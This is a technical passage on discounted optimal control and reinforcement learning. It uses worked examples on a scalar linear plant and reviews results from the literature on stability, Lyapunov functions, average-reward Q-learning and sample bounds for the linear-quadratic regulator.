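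1/γ = 1/(γP) + 4/(1+γP).

The right-hand side falls as γP rises, so a larger γ means a larger γP. At γP = 1 the right-hand side is 3. The optimal feedback therefore stabilises the plant if and only if γ exceeds 1/3.

| γ | Optimal feedback u | Next state | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.27x | 1.73x | 1.53x² |
| 0.3 | −0.92x | 1.08x | 2.84x² |
| 1/3 | −x | x | 3x² |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72x | 3.56x² |
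| 0.9 | −1.58x | 0.42x | 4.16x² |
| 0.99 | −1.61x | 0.39x | 4.23x² |

At γ = 0.3, the deviation grows by 8% per step under the optimal policy. After 30 steps it is ten times its initial size, but by then the discount weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so this growth has almost no effect on the discounted cost.

Any other feedback u = −kx has cost (1+k²)x²/(1−γ(2−k)²), as long as γ(2−k)² is below 1. At γ = 0.3, the stabilising feedback u = −1.5x has cost 3.51x². Ranking by return therefore puts the unstable policy first, ahead of every stable linear feedback.

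The feedback −1.05x stabilizes the system, reducing the deviation by 5% per step, and its discounted cost of 2.88x² is only about 1.5% above the optimum. A learner that has reached −1.05x through estimation error therefore keeps the plant stable, but loses that stability if more data bring it close to the optimal feedback, −0.92x. Better sample complexity cannot solve this problem, because the learner is converging to a policy that makes the plant unstable.

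Lowering γ can sometimes restore stability. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables whose optimal loop is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. The plant has eigenvalues of ±0.97, so it settles without any control. At very small γ, the optimal controller does almost nothing and the plant still settles. In the unstable range, the controller destabilises the plant by reducing the cost of the next few steps. De Brusse and colleagues found stabilising feedback whose cost was less than 0.1% above the optimum for the starting states they tried.

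These values of γ are far below the 0.9 or 0.99 common in reinforcement learning, but the threshold can be much higher for a plant that changes more slowly between decisions. Suppose the deviation of an uncontrolled plant grows by a factor a per step, and the input is weighted so that holding the deviation steady adds as much to the cost per step as the deviation itself. The plant above meets this condition with a = 2. The same derivation gives a threshold of 1/(2a−1), which is 0.98 for a = 1.01. At γ = 0.95, the deviation of that slower plant still grows by 0.7% per step under the optimal controller. Sampling a plant more often reduces its growth per step, so a discount factor that was safe at a slow sampling rate can be too small at a fast one.

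### What a finite discounted cost does guarantee

If the closed loop multiplies the deviation by c at every step, the cost of step t is proportional to c^(2t), and its discounted value to (γc²)^t. The sum is finite exactly when γc² is below 1, or

|c| < 1/√γ.

A finite discounted cost therefore guarantees only that the per-step growth factor |c| is below 1/√γ, while stability requires |c| below 1. The bound 1/√γ is 1.83 at γ = 0.3 and 1.005 at γ = 0.99. Even at γ = 0.99, a deviation that doubles every 139 steps has a finite discounted cost.

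Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, explain this limit with a change of variables. They multiply the state and input at time t by γ^(t/2). The discounted cost of the original variables then equals the undiscounted cost of the new ones, which follow the plant's equation with an extra factor of √γ. Minimising the discounted cost therefore stabilises this artificial plant. At γ = 0.3, the optimal loop multiplies the artificial plant's deviation by 1.08 × 0.55 = 0.59 at each step, so it converges quickly. The real plant diverges because, without the factor of 0.55, its deviation is multiplied by 1.08 at each step.

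With several state variables, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the closed-loop matrix replaces |c|. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026) prove in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* that the discounted cost is finite exactly when this value is below 1/√γ, provided the problem is detectable. Detectability means, roughly, that any motion that grows too fast affects the cost.

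Without detectability, even the weaker limit can fail. Gaitsgory and colleagues consider the same plant with cost u² alone. Zero input then has zero cost, so it is optimal for every γ, although the state doubles at each step. A hard constraint that keeps the state between −1 and 1 rules out zero input, so the controller must account for the state even though the cost does not. For γ between 0.5 and 1, the optimal feedback then multiplies the deviation by 1/(2γ) at each step and stabilises the plant.

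A lower cost tightens the limit on growth. By a lemma in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026), a linear feedback with cost J at discount factor γ also has finite cost at every discount factor below γJ/(J−ℓ₀), where ℓ₀ is a lower bound on the weight of the state in the stage cost. For the optimal loop at γ = 0.3, starting from a deviation of 1, J is 2.84 and ℓ₀ is 1, so the cost is finite at every discount factor below 0.46. This lowers the growth limit from 1.83 to 1.47, which still does not establish stability.

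Control theorists noticed the conflict long before anyone proved finite-sample bounds. *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977) studied plants whose parameters vary randomly at each step. If x(t+1) = a(t)x(t) + u(t) and a(t) has a variance of 1.5, the controller cannot predict a(t), so the mean squared deviation grows by at least 50% per step under any linear feedback. An optimal discounted policy still exists for every discount factor γ below 2/3.

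Ku and colleagues concluded that stability needs a separate analysis whenever the cost is discounted. They also wrote that optimality and stability do not conflict if the parameters are known exactly, but the example with the threshold of 1/3 contradicts that claim. This example is also more troubling than theirs, because many feedbacks stabilise the plant, yet the one that is optimal under the discounted criterion does not.

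### Stable loops that earn little

A stable loop can also have a poor return. The feedback −2.9x turns the scalar plant into x(t+1) = −0.9x(t), which converges but overshoots the target at every step and uses large inputs. At γ = 0.9 its discounted cost is 34.7x², more than eight times the optimum. The feedback −0.98x lets the deviation grow by 2% per step, yet its discounted cost is lower, at 30.8x². An unstable policy can therefore have a higher return than a stable one even at a discount factor for which the optimal policy is stable.

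A system can also be stable at an undesirable state. If the operator always waits, the starter machine would pass a stability test for the off state, although it receives no reward there. A stability test therefore needs the right target, and it does not measure how much reward the policy loses before reaching it.

Quan points out that the two criteria are more closely related than these examples suggest, because under suitable conditions a stabilising feedback is optimal for some cost. For example, the feedback −1.05x is optimal for the cost x² + u² at γ ≈ 0.357. This helps a designer who can still choose the cost and the discount factor, but if both are fixed, the optimal feedback may not stabilise the system.

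### Tasks in which return is what matters

One defense of the classical bounds is that many tasks do not need asymptotic stability. If a task ends with probability 1−γ after each step, its discounted return equals the expected total reward before it ends. At γ = 0.99 the task lasts 100 steps on average, and the policy with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per step has a 0.1% chance of failing before the end. The loss of 0.1 from a return of 100 is then a fair measure of the risk. Growth of 8% per step is also harmless at γ = 0.3, because the task lasts 1.4 steps on average.

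Games, dialogues and many robot exercises end or restart, and a machine with two states cannot diverge. In these cases return measures what the user wants, so a finite-sample bound on return is the right guarantee. Failures are also acceptable if an operator can restart the plant cheaply and the reward includes the cost of each restart.

Experiments by Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show both the strength and the limits of this reply. They trained three deep reinforcement learning algorithms on seven simulated control tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, and all three earned far more reward than a controller that did nothing. They then measured how fast two closed-loop trajectories separate when they start from nearly the same state. In the three walking or running tasks and the one standing task, the trajectories separated exponentially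 but stayed within a bounded region, which is characteristic of chaos. This is compatible with doing the task well, because a walker does not need to converge to a fixed point.

A high average return does not make behaviour predictable, even in a task of limited length. In one walking task, changing the initial angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees made the motion diverge visibly after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably between such starts. The average is therefore not enough for a user who cares about the worst run.

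The reply does not cover a reactor or a power grid that must run without restarts. In such systems, γ usually does not describe when the task ends, and designers choose it partly for computational convenience. The contraction argument needs γ below 1, and as de Brusse and colleagues note, a small γ can let a program learn from limited data. The finite-sample bounds give designers another reason to choose a small γ, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the leading term of the minimax rate for tables by 343. On the scalar plant, however, the optimal loop is unstable at γ = 0.3 and stable at γ = 0.9.

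de Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, go further than the reply about bounded tasks. They argue that designers often do not need to change the discounted objective to obtain a stable policy. In deterministic continuous control, they prove that near-optimal policies give practical stability, and that the region around the target vanishes as the approximation error goes to zero and then γ goes to 1. The scalar plant at γ = 0.3 has no such region, because its optimal loop carries every nonzero state away from the target. Their conclusion can therefore hold only if γ is large enough for the plant and cost in question, and a finite-sample bound on return does not show whether it is.

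## When the discounted value function does prove stability

The optimal value function can show whether γ is large enough for stability. In cost form, V(x) is the smallest discounted cost from state x. Under conditions on the plant and the stage cost, V is a Lyapunov function of the optimal closed loop, which proves the loop stable. A policy based on learned values can then achieve practical stability if the learning error is small at every relevant state.

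### How a Lyapunov function works

Suppose that a function V satisfies ax² ≤ V(x) ≤ bx² for positive numbers a and b, and that every step of the closed loop lowers V by at least cx². Each step then removes at least a fraction c/b of V, so after t steps

V(x(t)) ≤ (1−c/b)^t · V(x(0)) and |x(t)| ≤ √(b/a) · (1−c/b)^(t/2) · |x(0)|.

The second inequality implies both parts of asymptotic stability, since the deviation never exceeds √(b/a) times its initial size and converges to zero. The proof compares V only before and after a single step, but it must do so at every state in the region of interest.

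With several state variables, a stable loop can move the state away from the target for a few steps before bringing it back, so the squared distance may rise at first even though another choice of V falls at every step. A loop that fails the test for one V may therefore still be stable.

### Where the discounted cost falls

Let u be the optimal input at x, and x⁺ the next state. The Bellman equation in cost form is V(x) = ℓ(x,u) + γV(x⁺). Solving for V(x⁺) and subtracting V(x) gives

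V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1−γ)V(x) − ℓ(x,u)]/γ.

V therefore falls wherever ℓ exceeds (1−γ)V, which is a weighted average of the present and all future stage costs, with weight (1−γ)γ^t on the cost t steps ahead. V rises when future costs are high enough to bring this average above the present cost. Without discounting, V would fall by exactly ℓ at each step.

For the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with stage cost x² + u², the stage cost under the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 is 3.49x². This exceeds (1−γ)V, which is 0.42x², so V falls from 4.16x² to 0.74x² in one step. At γ = 0.3, the stage cost is 1.85x², which is less than the 1.99x² of (1−γ)V, so V rises by 17% per step.

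Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher (2015) use this argument in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* for nonlinear plants in continuous time, where a cost g incurred at time t has weight e^(−Ct). Along an optimal trajectory, V changes at the rate CV − g. If KV ≤ g for every state and input, with K larger than the discount rate C, then V decays at least as fast as e^(−(K−C)t). The target is asymptotically stable if V also lies between two increasing functions of the distance to the target.

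Because the condition must hold for every input, including zero, the test can use only the part of the cost that depends on the state. For the scalar plant in discrete time, with V = Px², this version of the test requires x² > (1−γ)Px². Equality holds at P = 1/(1−γ), which the equation for P gives when γ = 3/4. The test therefore proves stability only for γ above 3/4, although the optimal loop is stable for every γ above 1/3. Including the cost of the optimal input removes this gap for the scalar plant, because with a single state variable Px² falls exactly when |x| does.

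### Controllability and detectability

V is usually unknown, so researchers replace the condition on V with conditions on the plant. One is controllability, which here means that from every state some inputs drive the plant to its target at a bounded total cost. The optimal cost cannot exceed that bound, which gives an upper bound on V.

Suppose, for instance, that suitable inputs keep the deviation below M·e^(−δt) times its initial size, and that the inputs shrink in the same way. For a quadratic cost with weight λ on the input, Gaitsgory and colleagues prove stability for every discount rate C below 2δ/((1+λ)M²−1). If the deviation may at first double (M = 2) and then decays at δ = 1 per second, with λ = 1, this limit is 2/7 per second. That corresponds to γ above 0.972 for a controller that acts ten times a second and 0.997 for one that acts a hundred times.

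Such limits can be stricter than necessary or hard to compute. In the paper's numerical example, the controller steers a predator-prey model to a chosen equilibrium by removing predators. The analysis gave no easily computable limit on C, but the simulated trajectories converged at all four rates tested, from 0.1 to 1.

In 2017, Postoyan and colleagues combined controllability with detectability, and Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs*, extended both conditions to plants and costs that change with time. Let σ(x) measure the distance to the target. A simple form of detectability requires a function W, never negative, with

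W(x⁺) − W(x) ≤ −aσ(x) + ℓ(x,u)

for some a > 0, every state and every input. If the stage cost is small while σ is large, W must fall. It cannot fall below zero, so this situation cannot last.

For example, suppose a plant has variables y and z, where z halves at each step by itself and the stage cost is y². The cost does not depend on z, but W = (4/3)z² decreases by exactly z² per step, so the condition holds with σ = y² + z² and a = 1. The scalar plant with cost u² alone does not satisfy the condition, because W would have to decrease forever under zero input.

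Adding W to V gives a Lyapunov function. Since V(x) = ℓ + γV(x⁺) and W is never negative, the sum Y = V + W satisfies

γY(x⁺) ≤ Y(x) − aσ(x).

If Y is at most bσ, then Y(x⁺) is at most (1−a/b)/γ times Y(x), so Y falls whenever γ > 1 − a/b. Benahmed and colleagues apply this threshold to a nonlinear plant with three state variables and two inputs. There, a = 1 and b = 22/5, so any γ above 17/22, or about 0.77, is enough. For the scalar plant, b must be at least the largest P over all γ, which is 4.24, so the threshold is 0.76. A related derivation in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a threshold of b/(a+b), or 0.81.

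Some plants have no finite b. Benahmed and colleagues mention x(t+1) = x(t)/(1+x(t)), which goes from x = 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. It converges so slowly that, with cost x², the undiscounted total cost from a small x is about x, which is much larger than x². The general argument then guarantees a decrease in V only where x² > (1−γ)x, which means x > 1−γ. In other plants, V grows too fast far from the target, and the guarantee fails there.

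For this reason, the basic theorem of Postoyan and colleagues gives semiglobal practical stability. For any bounded set of starting states and any small region around the target, all those states reach the region if γ is close enough to 1. Stronger assumptions, such as a finite b, give stronger stability.

### Plants with persistent noise

If noise disturbs the plant at every step, no policy can hold the state at the target, and the undiscounted cost is usually infinite. The formula for the change in V still holds on average. Suppose the scalar plant receives noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Then

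V(x) = Px² + 0.01·γP/(1−γ),

so (1−γ)V contains the constant 0.01γP, which tends to 0.042 as γ approaches 1. V can fall on average only where the stage cost exceeds this constant.

In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind for nonlinear plants. They assume a version of detectability that allows for noise, and that any unbounded growth in V as γ approaches 1 is nearly the same for all states. Then, for any bounded set of starting states and any failure probability p, there are a time T and a threshold for γ such that, if γ is above the threshold, the state enters a particular region within T steps with probability above 1−p. This region is slightly larger than the set where the detectable part of the stage cost is below the noise constant. For the scalar plant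 with γ near 1, it extends to about 0.21 from the target, roughly twice the state's long-run standard deviation.

This property is called recurrence, and it is weaker than stability. Moldenhauer and colleagues borrow an analogy from earlier work, in which a robot walking on randomly rough ground eventually falls with probability 1 but keeps returning to certain walking postures until then. A γ closer to 1 lengthens the expected time to failure. The theorem also covers policies that exceed the optimal cost by a known amount at each decision, though the region is then larger. Under continuity assumptions, it still holds when the model has small errors.

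### Sharper tests and stabilising designs

For linear plants with quadratic costs, de Brusse and colleagues show that these tests can fail to prove stability over a wide range of γ for which the loop is stable. The optimal loop for their earlier plant with two state variables is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, but the test that counts the full stage cost, including the input, proves stability only when γ is at least 0.97. The test requires V to decrease at every step from every state, and in this plant V can rise temporarily even when the loop is stable.

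Their first new condition lowers the requirement to 0.30. The proof is by contradiction and does not use a Lyapunov function. If some motion of the closed loop failed to shrink, the equation for the optimal cost would contradict the condition. For the scalar plant, the condition gives exactly γ > 1/3.

Their second condition adds a quadratic correction to γV, and a suitable correction exists if and only if the loop is stable. The correction may be negative at some states, as long as the sum is positive at every state other than the target. Checking this condition requires the closed-loop matrix, but an engineer who has that matrix can determine stability directly from its eigenvalues. The first condition is more useful for learning because it requires only the value function, the cost weights and the matrix that describes how inputs act on the plant.

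If the optimal feedback is unstable, a designer can look for a stabilising one with only slightly higher cost. De Brusse and colleagues give two methods based on convex optimisation. One minimises an upper bound on the cost from a given starting state, and in their example the resulting feedback had a cost up to 30% above the optimum. The other searches for a stabilising feedback as close as possible to the optimal one, and it produced the near-optimal results reported earlier.

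They also modify policy iteration so that it never leaves the set of stabilising feedbacks. Each round moves only a fraction α of the way from the current feedback to the improved one, with α small enough to keep the loop stable. The cost never rises from one round to the next. All three methods require a model of the plant.

These designs also need a margin. For the scalar plant at γ = 0.3, the feedback u = −kx is stabilising when k is between 1 and 3. As k approaches 1 from above, the discounted cost decreases towards 2.857x², which is 0.6% above the optimum, but at k = 1 the deviation no longer shrinks. No stabilising feedback therefore attains the lowest cost, and minimising cost alone pushes k towards 1, making the loop converge ever more slowly. Requiring a minimum speed of convergence avoids this.

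### What a learning error leaves

Suppose a program knows the optimal action values Q(x,u), which are now costs, to within ε at every state and input. As with a table, the greedy input u then loses at most 2ε in a single decision, so Q(x,u) is at most V(x) + 2ε. Since Q(x,u) = ℓ(x,u) + γV(x⁺),

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ [(1−γ)V(x) + 2ε − ℓ(x,u)]/γ.

This guarantees a decrease in V only where ℓ exceeds (1−γ)V + 2ε. Near the target, V shrinks but 2ε does not, so this guarantees at best practical stability.

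For the scalar plant with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the greedy input is unknown, so only the x² term of the cost is guaranteed. V is therefore certain to fall when x² > 0.416x² + 0.02, or when |x| is above about 0.185. In the region where |x| is smaller, V may rise, but the inequality keeps it below its value at the edge, so a state that enters the region stays there. From |x| = 1, the bound guarantees a deviation below 0.2 after 31 steps, while the exact optimal policy needs two. Halving the width of the region requires an ε four times smaller, which takes 16 times as much data because the sample bounds grow as 1/ε².

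Asymptotic stability requires the error to vanish at the target. If the error at x is below 0.29x² (about 7% of V) for every input, V falls everywhere except at the target. Gaitsgory and colleagues likewise require an accuracy proportional to V and note that any fixed error leaves only practical stability.

Quartz and colleagues find the same limit for neural-network policies that are uniformly close to an optimal one. To fix this, they estimate a linear model from data near the target, compute its optimal feedback and train the policy to match that feedback's slope at the target. In their simulations, a standard deep actor-critic method brought the system into a small neighbourhood of the target but left it oscillating, while the modified policy made it converge. For low-dimensional plants such as an inverted pendulum, they verified asymptotic stability with an automated solver. But their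 convergence theorem assumes that training can bring the policy arbitrarily close to the optimum, which a finite-sample bound would have to prove.

The argument with ε requires a uniform error bound over a continuous region that the state never leaves. The tabular theorems bound the largest error, but only over a finite table. In the scalar example, V has slope 8.3 at x = 1, so a uniform grid from −1 to 1 needs about 830 cells for V to vary by at most 0.01 between the centre and the edge of each cell. A plant with three such variables would need more than 500 million cells. The table would still describe a coarser process than the plant, which adds an error that the sample bounds do not include. Least-squares methods handle continuous states directly, but their bounds limit only the root-mean-square error.

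The error bound must also hold on a region that the state cannot leave. The set where V is at most some number c is such a region if V is certain to decrease at its edge. In the scalar example, the interval from −1 to 1 has this property. But the program has only an estimate of V, so it must allow a margin for error when choosing the set. The bound must also cover every input available in the region. If the program underestimates the cost of even one untried input, the greedy policy can choose that input and carry the state out of the region.

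### The price of a discount factor near 1

Raising γ makes it easier to guarantee that V decreases, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the leading term for Q-learning by 10⁴. For the scalar plant with ε = 0.01, this change shrinks the guaranteed region only from 0.185 to 0.145. Reducing ε to 0.0061 at γ = 0.9 gives the same region with only 2.7 times as much data.

The next table fixes the region at 0.185 and the number of cells, and compares the leading terms at different γ.

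| γ | Permitted error ε | Leading term relative to γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.0006 | 7.5 |
| 0.84 | 0.0059 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.016 | 3,700 |

At γ = 3/4 or below, no positive error is small enough for the stability proof. Just above this threshold the permitted error is tiny, and near 1 the effective horizon is long. Both increase the amount of data needed, which is lowest at a γ of about 0.84. Finding this value requires P, which describes the value function that the program is trying to learn. A designer who does not know the threshold can only choose a cautiously high γ and collect the extra data.

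Even a γ at the threshold can make the sample bound very large. For the slower plant from the previous section, whose uncontrolled deviation grows by 1% per step, the test that counts only the state cost requires γ above 0.995. The bound's leading term is then about 170,000 times its value at γ = 0.9.

### Dropping the discount

A program can avoid the choice of γ by optimising the long-run average per step. If c is the smallest average cost, the relative value function h satisfies

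h(x⁺) − h(x) = c − ℓ(x,u)

under the optimal policy. If a noiseless plant can rest at its target at no cost, c is zero and h falls by exactly ℓ at every step. With a learning error of 0.01, h for the scalar plant surely falls outside |x| = 0.14, and no threshold for γ enters the argument.

The average criterion also corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where a policy that fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per step has a higher discounted return than a safe policy earning 0.998 per step. Failure is permanent, so the risky policy's long-run average reward is zero.

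Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, prove the first finite-sample bound on the final estimate of average-reward Q-learning along a single trajectory. The update is ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1. Adding the same number to every entry of the Q-table doesn't change any decision, so they measure error by the span, which is half the difference between the largest and smallest entries of the error. If the learning rates are large enough, the mean squared span error falls as 1/k in the number of steps k, up to logarithmic factors.

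The learning rate for each pair must depend on how often the trajectory has visited that pair. If all pairs share a rate, the algorithm converges to a wrong table unless the trajectory visits all pairs equally often. For the starter machine under the coin-flip policy, the equation for a shared rate gives the on state a value 1 higher than the off state's, but the correct difference is 4.

To reach an error of ε, their bound requires a number of transitions of order

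(SA)³/(μ_min²(1−β)⁵ε²),

where β is the factor by which the Bellman operator contracts the span. For 400 equally visited pairs with β = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 10¹⁸, compared with 4 × 10⁶ for discounted Q-learning at γ = 0.9. Chen and Nanda expect that better analysis can reduce most of these powers, though not the dependence on ε.

The more serious obstacle for control is the assumption that β is below 1. In the sufficient condition, β is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If two pairs never lead to the same next state, the distance is 1 and the operator does not contract the span. For example, if two tables differ by 1 at every next state of the first pair and agree elsewhere, the span of their difference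 is the same before and after the update.

The starter machine fails the condition, because waiting while it is on keeps it on and pressing turns it off. Every deterministic plant in which two pairs lead to different states also fails, although these are the plants for which h is an ideal Lyapunov function. Noise helps only if it is large compared with the effect of the inputs. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and two inputs lead to average next states that are 1 apart, then 1−β is at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the factor (1−β)^−5 is at least 10³¹.

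The theorem also requires a behaviour policy that can reach every state from every other, so it excludes permanent failure. If an operator restarts the failed plant, this condition can hold, but the ranking of the two policies may reverse again, because the risky policy has the higher average reward unless each restart takes more than about 200 steps.

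## Linear systems and queues: stability from finite data

The guarantee for average-reward Q-learning has to hold for arbitrary tables, and its assumptions exclude most deterministic plants. A learner that knows the form of the plant can do much better. The best-studied case is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which n state variables and p inputs follow

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).

Here w is random noise, the learner does not know the matrices A and B, and the stage cost is quadratic and positive unless the state and input are both zero. The optimal policy is a linear feedback u = −Kx, and the closed loop is stable if every eigenvalue of A − BK has absolute value below 1. A and B are the same at every state, so measurements near the target also show how the plant behaves far from it.

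### What a finite cost proves

Without noise or discounting, a finite total cost proves stability. Each stage cost is at least a fixed multiple of the squared deviation, so the sum can be finite only if the deviation goes to zero. With persistent noise, the same argument applies to the average cost per step. For the scalar plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), setting γ = 1 in the earlier formula for the cost of u = −kx gives

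(1+k²)x²/(1−(2−k)²)

if k is between 1 and 3, and infinite cost otherwise. A theorem that bounds a policy's loss of undiscounted cost by any finite amount, however large, therefore also proves that the policy is stable. With discounting, even a loss of zero was not enough.

A bound on the cost also limits how slowly the loop can converge. If the cost from a deviation of 1 is at most J, the loop multiplies deviations at each step by a factor c with c² ≤ 1 − 1/J. For J = 10, this gives |c| ≤ 0.95.

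The optimal feedback for this plant is k = 1.618, which multiplies the deviation by 0.382 at each step. The loop stays stable if the error in k is less than 0.618. Stability therefore requires only a fixed accuracy, which a finite amount of data can provide.

Every finite experiment has a finite cost, whether or not the loop is stable. Over 100 steps, a loop with c = 1.001 looks almost the same as one with c = 0.999. Learning methods therefore use the linear structure to infer the long-run behaviour, either from estimates of A and B or from a quadratic value function.

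### Fitting a model and allowing for its error

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use a model-based method. They run N independent experiments of T steps each, starting at the target and applying random inputs, and fit A and B by least squares. Their analysis uses only the last transition of each experiment, so the samples are independent. The errors in the estimates of A and B then fall as √((n+p)/N).

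Suppose the fitted scalar model has coefficients â and b̂, so that the feedback k gives the model a loop factor of ĉ = â − b̂k. The true loop factor is

ĉ + (a − â) − k(b − b̂),

so the true loop is stable if the combined error is smaller than 1 − |ĉ|. With several variables, let M be the largest factor by which the fitted loop can amplify a disturbance of any frequency, which is 1/(1−|ĉ|) in the scalar case. The true loop is stable if M times the combined model error is below 1. This is another small-gain argument, and here it does concern a plant and its controller.

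Dean and colleagues build this condition into the design. Their program minimises an upper bound on the cost over all models within the estimated error, and accepts only controllers that pass the test. If the model error is small enough, the excess cost, as a fraction of the optimal cost, is at most five times the product of that error and the M of the optimal loop. About (n+p)/ε² experiments then suffice to keep this fraction within ε.

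For the scalar plant, the theorem requires the error in a plus 1.618 times the error in b to be at most 0.124. With six-step experiments, δ = 0.05, and inputs and noise that each have standard deviation 1, the explicit error bounds guarantee this after about 900,000 experiments. Judging by ordinary standard errors, about 700 would be enough.

The method needs no stabilising controller at the start, because each experiment is short. But someone must return the plant to its target after each one, and the scalar plant's deviation has a standard deviation of 52 after six steps. Instability does make a plant easier to identify, because the plant amplifies its inputs. Dean and colleagues observe that unstable systems are easy to estimate but hard to control, while the opposite holds for strongly damped systems.

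Allowing for model error matters in practice. Dean and colleagues simulated a plant with three weakly coupled variables that grow by about 1% per step, and penalised inputs a thousand times as heavily as deviations. After 60 six-step experiments, the ordinary LQR feedback for the fitted model stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of 100 trials. The heavy penalty on inputs makes the optimal controller act weakly. Even with the exact model, its loop shrinks deviations by only 3 to 4% per step, so a small model error can destabilise it. The ordinary design gives no indication of this instability, whereas the robust design problem is detectably infeasible if the uncertainty is too large. In the trials where the ordinary feedback worked, it often did better on the LQR objective than the robust feedback.

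The guarantee would not hold with discounting. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proved a finite-sample bound for discounted LQR in 1997, but Dean and colleagues point out that his method may fail to stabilise the plant even with infinite data.

### Policy iteration from a stabilising start

The value of a linear feedback is exactly quadratic in the state, apart from a constant due to noise, so LSTD can represent it without approximation error using the n(n+1)/2 products of pairs of state variables. Tu and Recht prove that about n²/((1−γ)²ε²) transitions from one trajectory give a relative error of ε. Their bound also grows with the cube of the ratio between the largest and smallest long-run variances in the loop. If one variable halves at each step and another keeps 99% of its value, the cubed ratio is about 54,000.

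Tu and Recht's theorem assumes that the policy already stabilises the plant. If the true loop diverges but its discounted cost is finite, as with the optimal policy for the scalar plant at γ = 0.3, the trajectory has no stationary distribution and the proof does not apply. The sample bound for estimating one policy's value with LSTD grows as n², while the model-based bound for a complete controller grows as n. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that LSTD is worse, but in Tu and Recht's experiments least-squares policy iteration needed more data and was less robust than the model-based method.

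*Finite-time Analysis of Approximate Policy Iteration for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Krauth, Tu and Recht, 2019) extended the analysis to repeated policy improvement with average cost. Each round collects new data by running a known stabilising controller with random noise added to its inputs. About (n+p)³/ε² transitions per round and log(1/ε) rounds bring the feedback matrix within ε of the optimal one. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy produced in these rounds stabilises the plant.

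The Bellman equation explains why the intermediate policies remain stable. Let V be the undiscounted cost of a stabilising policy on the noiseless plant. The greedy input u minimises ℓ(x,u) + V(x⁺), where x⁺ is the next state, and the old input makes this sum equal to V(x). Hence

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x,u),

so the old policy's value function is a Lyapunov function for the new policy. If the estimate of V is slightly wrong, the decrease is smaller but still positive. On the scalar plant, exact policy iteration from the barely stable k = 1.05 gives 1.91, 1.65 and 1.62 in three rounds.

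If policy iteration starts from u = 0, which does not stabilise the system, the true cost is infinite, but the value equation V = 1 + 4V still has the solution V = −1/3. Exact policy iteration from this meaningless value converges to k = −0.618, and the resulting loop multiplies the deviation by 2.6 at each step.

Krauth and colleagues use the stability of the loop instead of discounting to obtain a contraction, so their bound contains no effective horizon. However, its constants are enormous. One of them is the 42nd power of a ratio that equals 53 for the scalar plant with k = 1.5 as the starting controller, so the bound exceeds 10⁷² transitions. They chose such conservative powers to keep the formula simple.

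### Discount annealing

In 2018, Maryam Fazel and co-authors proved that policy gradients reach the optimal LQR feedback from any stabilising controller, but left open how to find such a controller using policy gradients. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, solved this problem with discount annealing, which starts with a very small discount factor.

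As shown earlier, discounting a linear problem is equivalent to multiplying A and B by √γ. If γ is small enough, the scaled plant is stable without control. The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with the zero controller and a γ at which its discounted cost is finite.
2. Improve the controller by policy gradients until its cost at this γ is within n of the minimum.
3. Search for a larger γ at which the same controller costs between 2.5 and 8 times as much, and return to step 2. Once γ reaches 1, run policy gradients one last time and stop.

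For the scalar plant, the zero controller has finite cost if γ is below 1/4. The following run starts at γ = 0.2 and, for simplicity, optimises fully in each round. Costs are for a starting deviation of 1.

| γ | Cost of the inherited controller | Improved k | True loop factor | Cost after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 2.24 |
| 0.45 | 9.8 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 4.24 |

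After the first round the true loop is still unstable, but its cost is finite for every γ up to 0.52, so γ can be raised to 0.45. The second controller already stabilises the plant, and its cost less than doubles when γ rises to 1, so the program can go directly to γ = 1.

Each increase in γ is possible because a near-optimal LQR controller still stabilizes a plant somewhat less damped than the one it was designed for. Perdomo and colleagues prove that γ grows by at least a fixed factor per round and that the algorithm stops after at most 64C⁴·ln(1/γ₀) rounds. Here γ₀ is the first discount factor and C is the optimal undiscounted cost averaged over starting states. For the scalar plant this bound is about 33,000 rounds, while the table shows two increases. The number of simulated runs is polynomial in C and the sizes of A and B.

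A single discounted problem cannot replace the sequence. Perdomo and colleagues consider a plant in which one variable doubles at each step and the other vanishes. For any quadratic cost and any discount factor γ small enough to make the zero controller's cost finite, they find an input matrix B for which the system is controllable but the discounted optimum is unstable. A designer who does not know B therefore cannot rule out this instability by choosing a better cost function.

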